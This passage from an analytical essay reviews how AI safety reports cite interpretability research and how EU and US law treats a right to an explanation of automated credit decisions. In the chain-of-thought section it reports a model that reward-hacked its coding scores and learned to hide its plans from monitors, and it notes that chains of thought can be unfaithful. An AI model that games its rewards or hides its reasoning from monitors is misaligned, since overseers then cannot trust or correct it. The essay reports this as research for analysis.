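The sentence they removed claimed that the techniques work and that nothing else does the same job. Neither claim had much support when the first Consensus appeared in May 2025. Two months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had estimated that their circuit graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Marks has reported that a simple search of the training data also helped to find a flaw planted in a model. A little further on, Song and colleagues themselves write that an AI system's goals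 "cannot be inspected directly", which is hard to reconcile with assessing its cognition.

The 2026 drafters also added that some companies have begun to supplement their safety tests with interpretability and to monitor "model cognition" while a system runs. For the monitoring, they cite *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár and colleagues. A probe usually looks for one chosen signal, so "cognition" is too broad a term for what it detects.

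Immediately afterwards, the drafters write that it is unclear whether new mechanistic techniques are broadly useful or can compete with simpler ones. They cite no experiment for this doubt, but it is consistent with Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, in which a linear probe beat detectors built from sparse autoencoders. The probes for Gemini are arguably one of these simpler methods, so their success isn't evidence for the newer techniques. In 2025, the drafters had mentioned beating simpler methods only as a research goal, leaving readers to infer that the techniques were not generally doing so yet.

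An official in a hurry might stop reading before reaching the doubts about interpretability. Most topics in the 2026 Consensus begin with a short list of updates, advantages and challenges. The list on understanding AI systems gives as an advantage that the techniques "offer unique ways to identify and address manipulation, deception" and other harmful behaviour. It gives as a challenge that it is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" mechanistic interpretability offers. Both statements can be true if only these methods look inside a model, but doing so turns out not to help much. However, "identify and address" implies that the techniques work. Quoted alone, the advantage is a stronger claim than the one the drafters removed, because it names the failures that worry people most.

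The same chapter's overview did not change either. In both editions it describes interpretability as a way to "look into the black box" and understand why a system behaves as it does. The 2026 edition also has a note that translates the priorities for policymakers, and the note does not mention mechanistic interpretability.

The 2026 drafters were more cautious than they needed to be in two places. They wrote that mechanistic techniques "could" aid discovery, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey and colleagues. By then Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had used the model's internal activity to reveal misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, so "have sometimes aided" would have been accurate.

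The drafters also deleted a 2025 suggestion that mechanistic methods could be used to check whether a model had really unlearned dangerous knowledge. Later in 2026, Shone and Dunlap ran such a check and found that most of the unlearning methods they examined appeared only to hide the knowledge.

### What a model "believes"

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and she asks its chatbot whether her postcode counted against her. The chatbot answers no. If that answer is false, it may be a mistake or a lie. To call it a lie, an investigator needs some evidence that the model internally represents the answer as false.

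Song and colleagues write that mechanistic techniques can in some cases "determine what the system assesses to be true or false". For this they cite *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. The paper fits two other passages where they cite it, on a model's internal goals and on testing safety methods, but it is an odd source for a claim about what a system considers true.

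The 2026 Consensus cites *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark study how language models represent true and false statements. The drafters probably confused it with another paper by the same first author. They also changed "determine" to "suggest". The weaker word is better, because a pattern that separates true from false statements in a researcher's dataset may fail on a chatbot's claim about a postcode.

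The same revision dropped a useful admission. In 2025 the drafters wrote that researchers sometimes have no insight into what a model takes to be true, and that the concept of honesty is then "operationally undefined", meaning that nobody can test for it. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues omitted this sentence and wrote instead that dishonesty in frontier systems has so far been "empirically characterizable". A reader could easily conclude that investigators can usually tell whether the chatbot lied to the applicant.

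### Unreliable tools or careless users

In the 2025 Consensus, "explainability" means feature attribution, or methods that attribute a model's behaviour to features of its input. This is much narrower than NIST's definition. Song and colleagues write that such methods can help determine who is accountable when a system fails. One of the two works they cite is a 2021 article by Gryz and Rojszczak, subtitled "No easy solution to the 'explainability' problem". The article may well discuss accountability, but its subtitle does not endorse these methods.

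In the next sentence, Song and colleagues write that "current explainability tools are often unreliable" and cite "Bordt". The reference list gives Bordt's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning and its Limitations*, whose subject is broad enough for such a general statement. It is easy to look up Bordt and colleagues' 2022 paper by mistake. That paper is about explanations in adversarial contexts, which would be a narrow basis for the statement, so a reader who checked it would wrongly accuse the drafters of widening its scope.

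The statement is fair, and the saliency tests by Adebayo and colleagues and the tests of nine methods by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues both support it. But the citation points to a whole dissertation without naming a chapter, so an official can't easily find the evidence for "often". Another weakness is that much of the research on feature attributions uses image classifiers and models of tabular data, while the Consensus is about general-purpose AI.

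Calling the tools "unreliable" places the fault in the tools themselves. A drafter could soften the warning by writing that the tools can mislead people if used incorrectly, and for some failures this would be right. For example, a bank uses the wrong version of SHAP if it gives an applicant conditional SHAP values when she needs to know which inputs its model used.

Careful use cannot fix every problem with an interpretability method. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's upper layers, however carefully anyone used them. Nobody has settled how large a neighbourhood LIME should use, so even a careful user has no correct setting to follow. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed most of the known features, and reading the features more carefully would not have helped.

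The gentler warning would therefore lead readers to blame users for some faults that lie in the methods, and regulators to choose the wrong remedy. Training staff would address careless use, but if the problem is the tool, a hospital should test it first, because well-trained staff will read an unfaithful heat map just as confidently.

In 2026 the Singapore drafters removed the paragraph on explainability tools. This makes sense in a text about frontier systems, since few people would try to explain a large chatbot with LIME alone. But an official who deals with lenders has to consult the older edition to find that paragraph's warning.

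### Chains of thought

Song and colleagues discussed chains of thought under interpretability, as one of the tools for finding out why a system behaves as it does. The 2026 drafters moved the passage to the chapter on control, where they list things a company can monitor. The passage fits better there, because a chain of thought can reveal a problem even when it doesn't explain why the system made a decision.

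The main claim barely changed between the two editions. In both, the drafters cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues for the statement that a chain of thought "does not always" faithfully show how a model reached its answer, though in 2026 they wrote "decisions" instead of "answer". "Decisions" is slightly broader than what Turpin and colleagues tested, and may make an official think of loans or parole. The drafters partly made up for this by specifying that one of their examples comes from a multiple-choice test. "Does not always" suits the evidence and is more careful than the "almost never" that Barez and colleagues used.

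The revision weakened another result. The 2025 version describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which a model wrote "let's hack" and then exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored. When the developers trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them instead of giving them up. The 2026 Consensus includes the hacking but omits the effect of this training. Bengio and colleagues still warn that systems "may learn to obfuscate their reasoning" under pressure from training, but without the experimental result, the warning reads like a conjecture rather than something researchers have observed.

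The warning's three citations make the evidence look broader than it is. They are OpenAI's web page about the experiment, the paper by Baker and colleagues, and the position paper by Korbak and colleagues.

The drafters are less careful with their wording when they address policymakers. In the note on priorities, they recommend "keeping" chains of thought honest and readable, and elsewhere they want to ensure that these texts "remain faithful". Both phrases imply that chains of thought are already faithful. An official who read only those lines would think the task was to preserve a good source of explanations, but the main text shows that this source is imperfect.

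The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is a supplement to the first report, published in November 2025, before the second edition. It has no section on interpretability, but it lists five places where a company can monitor an AI system. One of them is the model's internal computations, where monitoring can pick up "early signs of unsafe behaviour". The update gives no detection rate, although it warns that monitoring in general has substantial limitations.

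Bengio and colleagues write in the update that monitoring chains of thought can help researchers "understand why" a model produced a harmful response. They warn that a model may conceal suspicious steps if developers train it on feedback about them. That passage does not warn that a chain of thought may leave out the real reason even without such training. Their diagram labels the chain-of-thought monitor "check model reasoning" and has no box for internal computations. Anyone who copied the diagram into a briefing would present what a model writes as its reasoning and leave out the tools that examine its internal computations.

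The update makes more cautious claims about changing what a model knows. It describes research on removing concepts such as "violence" from a model's internal representations, and adds that people with the right skills can often undo the change with further training.

### Seven claims and the works cited for them

The table compares seven statements from the Singapore texts with the works the drafters cite for them. It omits the "uniquely allow" statement, which had no citation.

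| Statement | Work cited | Scope | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: internal methods can "determine" what a model takes to be true | Marks and colleagues | Different subject | Too strong | Probably the wrong paper |
| 2026: they can "suggest" it | Marks and Tegmark | Fits | Fits | Study of true and false statements |
| 2025: explainability tools are often unreliable | Bordt's dissertation | Wider than much of the research | Fits | No chapter given |
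| 2025 and 2026: chains of thought are not always faithful | Turpin and colleagues | Slightly wider in 2026 | Fits | Experiments |
| 2026: models may learn to hide their reasoning | OpenAI, Baker and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues | Fits | Weaker than the 2025 account | One experiment cited twice, and a position paper |
| 2026: internal methods could aid discovery | Sharkey and colleagues | Fits | Too cautious | Paper on open problems |
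| 2026: companies monitor "model cognition" | Kramár and colleagues | Wider than what a probe detects | Fits | Company research on its own model |

Only the first row contains a clear overstatement, which the drafters corrected a year later. The wording in two rows understates the evidence, which is a problem when officials are deciding what research to fund. The most common weakness, shown in the last column, is that readers usually can't tell from the text whether a citation leads to an experiment, an opinion or a research agenda.

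References to company publications are particularly hard to follow in the 2026 Consensus. It cites "Anthropic, 2026" for the use of interpretability in safety tests, but six entries in its reference list match that citation, including an article on the labour market. A link may take on-screen readers to the right entry, but anyone reading on paper has to guess that it is one of the system cards.

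### What the asterisks show

The International AI Safety Report's update has a simple way of showing where evidence comes from. A reference gets an asterisk if an AI company published it. It also gets one if it is a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, and at least half of its authors work for for-profit AI companies. The list of places to monitor shows how much the share can vary:

| What the company monitors | References | With an asterisk |
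|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 | 0 |
| Requests to the model | 4 | 2 |
| Internal computations | 2 | 0 |
| Chains of thought | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs | 2 | 1 |

By this definition, both references on chain-of-thought monitors come from companies, and neither reference on internal computations does. These four references are too few to describe the whole field, but an official can use them to decide where to look for a second opinion.

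The absence of an asterisk is less informative than its presence. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback has none, although most of its authors worked at OpenAI. This is probably because it appeared at an academic conference and so is not a preprint. Because the threshold is one half, a single author can also decide whether a preprint gets an asterisk. A preprint with 41 authors, 20 of them from companies, would not get an asterisk, but it would if one more company author were added.

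The Singapore texts have no asterisks, and the company connection is harder to see in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 one. In 2025, Song and colleagues cited the experiment by Baker and colleagues as "OpenAI-D". The 2026 citation gives the researchers' names, which is normal academic practice, but an official who doesn't know the names won't realise that a company was studying its own models.

An asterisk is not a reason to dismiss a result. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that their own company's model mentioned a hint only about a quarter of the time, which is an unfavorable result for the company. Some results can also come only from companies. The update cites three developers' own documents to show that they had added safeguards against biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues make the source clear in the sentence itself by writing that the developers "reported" doing so.

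The asterisk is most useful for favourable results about a company's own product, especially when outsiders lack the access to repeat them. Most findings about the inside of a closed model fit this description. For those findings, an official would learn more from a short note on who had access to the model and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test than from the asterisk alone.

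## The right to an explanation in law and in technical papers

Officials cite researchers when they write about explanations, and researchers also cite the law. A paper may mention a legal duty to explain as a reason for the research, because the duty gives an explanation method a practical use. Like other claims, these statements about the law can change as they are repeated. The best-known one is that the GDPR contains a "right to explanation". Researchers disputed this for years, until the EU Court of Justice decided much of the question in 2025.

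### What the GDPR provides

Someone whose loan application a bank's software has rejected can look to three parts of the GDPR.

Articles 13 to 15 set out what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data. The organisation must provide the information unprompted around the time it obtains the data, under Articles 13 and 14, and again when a person asks for it, under Article 15. For automated decisions, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences the person should expect.

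Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make them in some cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. It must then provide safeguards, including at least a right to have a human step in, to express a view and to contest the decision. Article 22 does not list a right to an explanation.

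In recital 71 of the GDPR, legislators repeat the safeguards from Article 22 and add a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which legislators give their reasons. They can help a court interpret unclear wording, but they don't create duties of their own.

### The dispute over recital 71

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford University wrote in a paper for machine learning researchers that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. They based this on the phrase "meaningful information" in the regulation's articles and on the wording of recital 71. They also described the law as an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that people can understand.

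Chung and colleagues explain how the articles and the recital might combine. People have a right to know the logic involved, so knowing it is one of their legitimate interests. Article 22 requires organisations to safeguard those interests, and recital 71 suggests that the legislators wanted these safeguards to include an explanation.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the binding text of the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. (Wachter and Mittelstadt also co-wrote that year's paper on counterfactual explanations.) They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. An organisation has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it makes a decision, so it can only be general. They read Article 15 the same way because its wording is almost the same. They also thought a court should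 not use recital 71 to add a right to an explanation to Article 22, because they saw "no ambiguities in the language" that would call for it. In their view, people have only a right to be informed about how the system functions.

The difference matters to the woman whose bank refused her because of her postcode. The bank could satisfy a right to be informed by telling her that its model considers income, debts, credit history and address, but a right to explanation would require it to tell her that her address had counted against her.

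The title of the 2017 paper says that the right "does not exist" in the GDPR, but the argument was partly a prediction of how judges would rule. Chung and colleagues point out that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi called their reading "only one possible future". A later paper that cited them as proving that no such right exists would overstate their claim.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The court first dealt with who makes an automated decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender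 draws strongly on it.

The ruling closed a gap in the law. Without it, the agency could have declined to explain the decision because it had not made it, and the lender often could not explain it because it did not have the model. The court did not have to settle what an explanation must contain.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The court found a right to an explanation in Article 15. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, and it used recital 71 to support this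 reading.

The customer could therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so the court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company considers the information a trade secret, it has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

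Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that a right to explanation exists. Article 22 does not list one, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued, but the court gave recital 71 more weight than they thought it should have.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. If the bank tells the woman it refused her because of her short credit history, the explanation fails, however convincing it is, because the bank's model did not apply that principle to her. An ISO/IEC "justification" could fail for the same reason, since it need not identify what affected the decision. Conditional SHAP values could also fail, because they can attribute influence to a postcode that the model ignores.

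However, the court did not set a test for faithfulness or specify how much a company may simplify. Common tests of faithfulness can disagree, so experts for the customer and the agency could give a judge contradictory answers. The ruling also covers only decisions within Article 22. People can demand an account of the procedure actually applied to them when a machine alone makes a decision with significant effects, but this does not mean that EU law now requires faithful explanations of AI in general.

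### Interpreting an output and explaining a decision

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that are easy to confuse. Both concern "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Annex III covers AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

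Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what the provider, the company that develops a system, must do for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act with that year's changes marked. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. The instructions must describe what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a system with no such function could apparently still comply.

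Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

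Suppose a software company sells a bank a credit model that scores applicants from 0 to 100. According to the instructions, a score below 40 indicates a high risk of default, and scores are less reliable for people who have recently moved to the country. A loan officer who sees a score of 35 can interpret it and knows when to be careful, which is the purpose of Article 13. But the instructions don't include the reasons for this applicant's score, so the bank may be unable to explain it to the applicant.

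It isn't clear that Article 86 would force the bank to find out. The bank could reply that the system gave her 35 points, that its threshold is 40, and that an officer reviewed the file and confirmed the refusal. That answer would describe the system's role and arguably the main elements of the bank's decision without giving any reason for the score. A court might well require more, as the Court of Justice did under the GDPR, but Article 86 has no phrase like "actually applied".

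Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a machine didn't make alone, such as when an officer considers the score and then refuses the loan. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone refused a loan by software alone would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

Article 86 also covers fewer systems than Article 13. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, such as managing road traffic or water supplies. If a hospital's X-ray software is high-risk only because it is a medical device, Article 13 protects the radiologist's ability to interpret its output, but the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

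*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) criticises the draft act for relying on explanations at all. It distinguishes disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents or data, from communication, in which the company describes what it has kept hidden. With communication, the company decides what to reveal, and nobody outside checks whether its account is accurate. The paper mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families after an algorithm had flagged them, and reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

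Their objection still applies to Article 86, because a deployer that did not build the model depends on what the provider chose to tell it. It applies less to the GDPR after the Austrian case, because a company that claims secrecy must now show the information to an authority or a court, which can check the company's account, although the customer may never see the details.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

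Article 13 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed less than a month before that date, postpones the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The legislators cited the lateness of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard to consult on what "sufficiently transparent" means. (The timeline dates the adoption of the postponement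 to 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself records votes on 16 and 29 June and a signature on 8 July.)

The European Commission had proposed to make the new dates depend on whether standards were available. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. Article 13 will therefore apply to credit models in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

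Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the legislators did not postpone the chapter it belongs to. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. On the most natural reading, nobody can use the right before then. A lawyer could argue that a system is already "listed in Annex III" whether or not the classification rule applies, and only a court could settle the point.

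| Provision | Who informs whom | About what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | The organisation that made the automated decision informs the person who asks | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Applies |
| AI Act Article 13 | The provider informs the deployer | How to interpret and use the system's output | From December 2027 for Annex III, August 2028 for regulated products |
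| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer informs the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably has no effect until December 2027 |

Some systems will remain outside the act even after these dates. If a company puts a credit model on the market before December 2027, the act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant refused by a bank in 2030 using an old, unchanged model may therefore have no right under Article 86, even though applicants at a bank with a newer model do. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

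The penalties differ too. A provider that breaches its obligations, including those in Article 13, can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 86, so each member state decides the penalty for a deployer that refuses to explain a decision.

### What technical papers say the law requires

Few machine learning papers need this much detail, but even a one-sentence summary can misstate who owes what to whom.

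Orgad and colleagues write in their position paper that the AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", and cite a web page with the text of Article 86. That article gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision, which they present as a required property of the system. Their claim is also too broad, because Article 86 leaves out medical devices and other regulated products. Article 13 would have been a better source, although it requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and does not mention explainability as such.

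The difference matters in a paper about the internal workings of neural networks, because a bank could probably answer an Article 86 request with a few sentences about its procedure, without knowing anything about neurons or circuits. Orgad and colleagues overstate the legal duty, though in the same paragraph they accurately describe Article 22 of the GDPR as a restriction with safeguards such as human intervention. They don't overstate what the methods can do, and they warn that nobody can yet credibly verify that a model lacks dangerous mechanisms.

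*Transparent AI* (2025) offers guidance to organisations. It was written by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, who work at or with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute that helps companies adopt AI. The paper states that the US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* "establishes interpretability as a fundamental civil right". The White House published the *Blueprint* in 2022 as a non-binding document, with a note that it was not US government policy, so it could not establish any right.

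Ramachandram and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it made a decision. The principle they refer to in the *Blueprint*, "Notice and Explanation", is that people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them. By their definitions, this is mostly explainability rather than interpretability.

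Their account of European law mixes the proposed AI Act with the enacted one. In one paragraph they call the Act "proposed", although it had been in force for a year, and write that providers must make systems interpretable by users and "affected parties". In the next they treat it as law and correctly report that it gives individuals a right to clear and meaningful explanations. A reader could easily conclude that an affected person is entitled to an interpretable system, when the Act entitles that person only to an explanation from the deployer.

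Ramachandram and colleagues also write that several jurisdictions "have established comprehensive AI interpretability requirements". Their examples include the *Blueprint* and Canada's AI and Data Act, a bill that had lapsed that January when Parliament's session ended. They correctly acknowledge that few regulations define a sufficient explanation or specify how to evaluate one, which is hard to reconcile with calling the requirements comprehensive.

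Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, confuse different parts of the AI Act in *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025). They write that the act requires transparency for high-risk uses, "particularly" for general-purpose AI. But general-purpose models have their own chapter, with separate duties that have applied since August 2025. A chatbot's developer may have to document its model under that chapter without having any duties under Article 13.

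Sengupta and colleagues then present mechanistic interpretability as a way to comply. They want companies to keep permanent logs that trace each output to circuits inside the model, and write that tracking where a model's internal representations come from "satisfies documentation requirements" under laws like the AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it doesn't require records of circuits. A bank could comply with an ordinary log of inputs, scores and errors. Sengupta and colleagues also acknowledge that important interpretability tools do not yet work on the largest models, and that the necessary tools and institutions "don't exist at scale". Companies therefore cannot yet carry out the proposal, though it may still be a good research goal.

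Chung and colleagues, several of whom are lawyers, make the opposite mistake. They wrote in 2024 that the AI Act does not refer to explainability and called its silence "deafening". But they were quoting the Commission's 2021 proposal. The final act contains Article 86 and mentions explaining outputs in Article 13. They also write that the Commission's ethics guidelines "clarify" Article 13 by requiring an understandable explanation, but the guidelines are voluntary and date from 2019, two years before the proposal.

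They concluded more broadly that explainability would become a requirement in practice for every AI model in the EU. They thought a proposed AI Liability Directive might be the strongest reason. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, and a company with an explainable system would have been better able to defend itself. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, as Syed and colleagues report, so the conclusion has lost one of its main supports.

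Syed and colleagues are themselves more careful, and do not claim that the GDPR or the AI Act creates a general duty to make models explainable. They write that the GDPR provides for meaningful information about automated decisions "in certain contexts", and that the AI Act imposes transparency and human oversight requirements on high-risk systems. For an AI agent that takes many steps, they expect compliance to depend more on reconstructing its inputs, tool use, approvals and results than on presenting its chain of thought.

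Part of the reason may be that Syed and colleagues cite laws from the official text and use them only to establish what the law requires, not whether it works. For example, they warn against making too much of the term "agentic AI" in the 2026 amendment, since no article defines an agent or attaches duties to one. The term appears there, apparently for the first time in binding EU law, but only as an example in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. But their passage on explanation duties is incomplete, because it mentions neither Article 86 nor the Court of Justice's rulings.

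### How a legal duty becomes evidence for a method

A technical paper that misstates the law in its introduction may mislead an official who reads it to find out how companies could comply. The error may do little harm among machine learning researchers, because they don't decide what banks owe their customers and a mistaken idea of the law can still lead to a useful method.

A paper can state that the law requires explainability and also offer or recommend ways to provide it, as *Transparent AI* does. After describing the legal requirements, Ramachandram and colleagues write that practitioners "can fulfill" them by designing interpretability into systems from the start. They later suggest that attention mechanisms can offer insight into how language models weigh the parts of a sentence, although Jacovi and Goldberg had reported doubts about this five years earlier. The paper also includes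 advice for regulators. It sensibly recommends inherently interpretable models and warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead, but an official who read only the pages on law could assume the methods are adequate.

Technical papers have an official route into policy through Article 96 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 13, among others, and to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 14, on human oversight, is already based on the assumption that suitable tools exist. It requires providers to enable the people who supervise a system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 sets a standard for how faithful those tools must be. If the Commission's drafters look for available methods in papers that cite the AI Act as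 a reason for using them, the law will have helped to produce the evidence that companies can comply with it.

The EDPS's 2025 guidance already comes close to this. It lists LIME and SHAP and, for these methods, cites only their inventors' papers. A researcher could now cite the guidance to show that regulators expect such methods, and a later official could cite the researcher. Each citation might be accurate, but nobody involved would have tested whether the methods give a refused applicant the real reason for the refusal.

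Chung and colleagues see a similar effect in the market, where they say new laws have encouraged companies to sell "half-baked" explanation products. They warn that governance could become box-ticking if legal thresholds replace scientific ones. A customer who sees a product advertised as compliant may assume that somebody has checked its explanations.

Legislators can require something that nobody yet knows how to do, so a legal duty is not evidence that any method can fulfil it. An official who finds a legal claim in a technical paper should look up the article of law it cites and check who must explain what to whom. To judge whether a method can fulfil that duty, the official needs a test of the method on the same kind of model and decision. Under the GDPR, the test would have to show that the explanation describes the procedure the company actually applied.

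## What happens when a duty to explain is met with an unfaithful explanation

When a bank has to explain a refusal, it chooses the explanation method, runs it on its own model and writes the notice, which is all the applicant sees. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purpose in this situation, because the bank can pick an explanation that suits it and nobody can refute the choice.

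### How a bank can choose its explanation

Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the most informative explanation possible, as when a developer debugs her own model or a company works with doctors on a tool to detect skin cancer. Their argument starts from adversarial contexts, where the parties' interests conflict. A refused loan applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory, while the bank would prefer to give her a reason she can't contest.

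A conflict of interests would matter little if every method gave the same answer, so Bordt and colleagues used public datasets and artificial data to measure how much choice a bank has.

| What the bank can choose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Four methods explain one person's income prediction by the same model | SHAP gives the first of twelve inputs a large role, while a counterfactual method gives the ninth the largest |
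| The counterfactual | German credit data with 20 inputs | More than 100 different counterfactuals for each person |
| The model | Boosted trees and logistic regression reach the same decision about a typical person | Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that work for the trees also work for the regression |
| The comparison group | SHAP on artificial data with two groups of people | Changing the group moves almost all of the attribution from one input to the other |

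In another test, the SHAP values of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

The comparison group is probably the easiest choice to overlook. SHAP measures an applicant against a reference group, which the bank picks. Suppose a bank calculates

risk = 3 × area rating − 2 × years of credit history

and refuses anyone whose risk is above 10. The area rating depends on the postcode and runs from 0 to 10. A woman from an area rated 8, with a two-year credit history, has a risk of 20. For a formula like this, interventional SHAP takes the difference between each of her inputs and the group's average, then multiplies it by the input's weight.

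| Comparison group | Average area rating | Average history | Risk from area | Risk from short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 | 6 years | +12 | +8 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 7 | 5.5 years | +3 | +7 |
| Her neighbours | 8 | 6 years | 0 | +8 |

Every row contains correct SHAP values. A bank that wants to avoid mentioning postcodes can compare the applicant with her neighbours, and its notice will then list only her short credit history. But if she had the average credit history of six years, her risk would be 12 and the bank would still refuse her. The bank would accept her if her area had the average rating of 4, which would make her risk 8.

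Bordt and colleagues write that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This is fair as a claim about ranking the inputs by importance, since the ranking depends on which comparison is used. Anyone who can run the model can still get definite answers to other questions, such as whether a different postcode would have changed the decision.

Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner could check an explanation's consistency this way, but they think she would be wasting her time, because once she can run the model, she can look for discrimination directly and ignore the bank's explanations. Even if the bank also gave her its code and training data, she could confirm that it had run SHAP properly but not that SHAP was the right choice.

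The experiments show how widely explanations can vary, but none shows a bank exploiting the variation. They cover only explanations of single decisions made from tabular data. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism does not apply to inherently interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial context. The bank in the example uses a formula that anyone could read, but it can still choose a convenient reason if it keeps the formula secret.

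### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

To find the principal reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires, a lender with a black-box model usually goes through four steps:

1. It uses SHAP or a similar method to calculate how much each input raised the applicant's risk.
2. It ranks the inputs that counted against her.
3. It combines related inputs and translates them into standard phrases, such as "length of credit history".
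4. It prints the top few, normally no more than four.

The reasons listed also depend on the comparison group. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements the act, allows a comparison either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the example above, the woman's area ranks first when she is compared with all applicants, but her credit history ranks first when she is compared with those who only just passed. In the second case, her area could be left off the notice if other problems filled the remaining lines. An important reason can also be lost when SHAP divides a combined effect between two inputs and both then rank too low to be listed, as in Shanklin and colleagues' credit case.

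The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed its advice on these methods more than once. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a bureau official wrote in a 2020 blog post that the rules had "built-in flexibility" that could be compatible with AI. The bureau later added a warning that the post was incomplete and that lenders may not use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions.

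The CFPB wrote in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders could not defend themselves by claiming that their model was too opaque to understand. It added in a note that post-hoc explanations "approximate models" and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The note summarizes the research carefully and puts the burden of proof on the lender.

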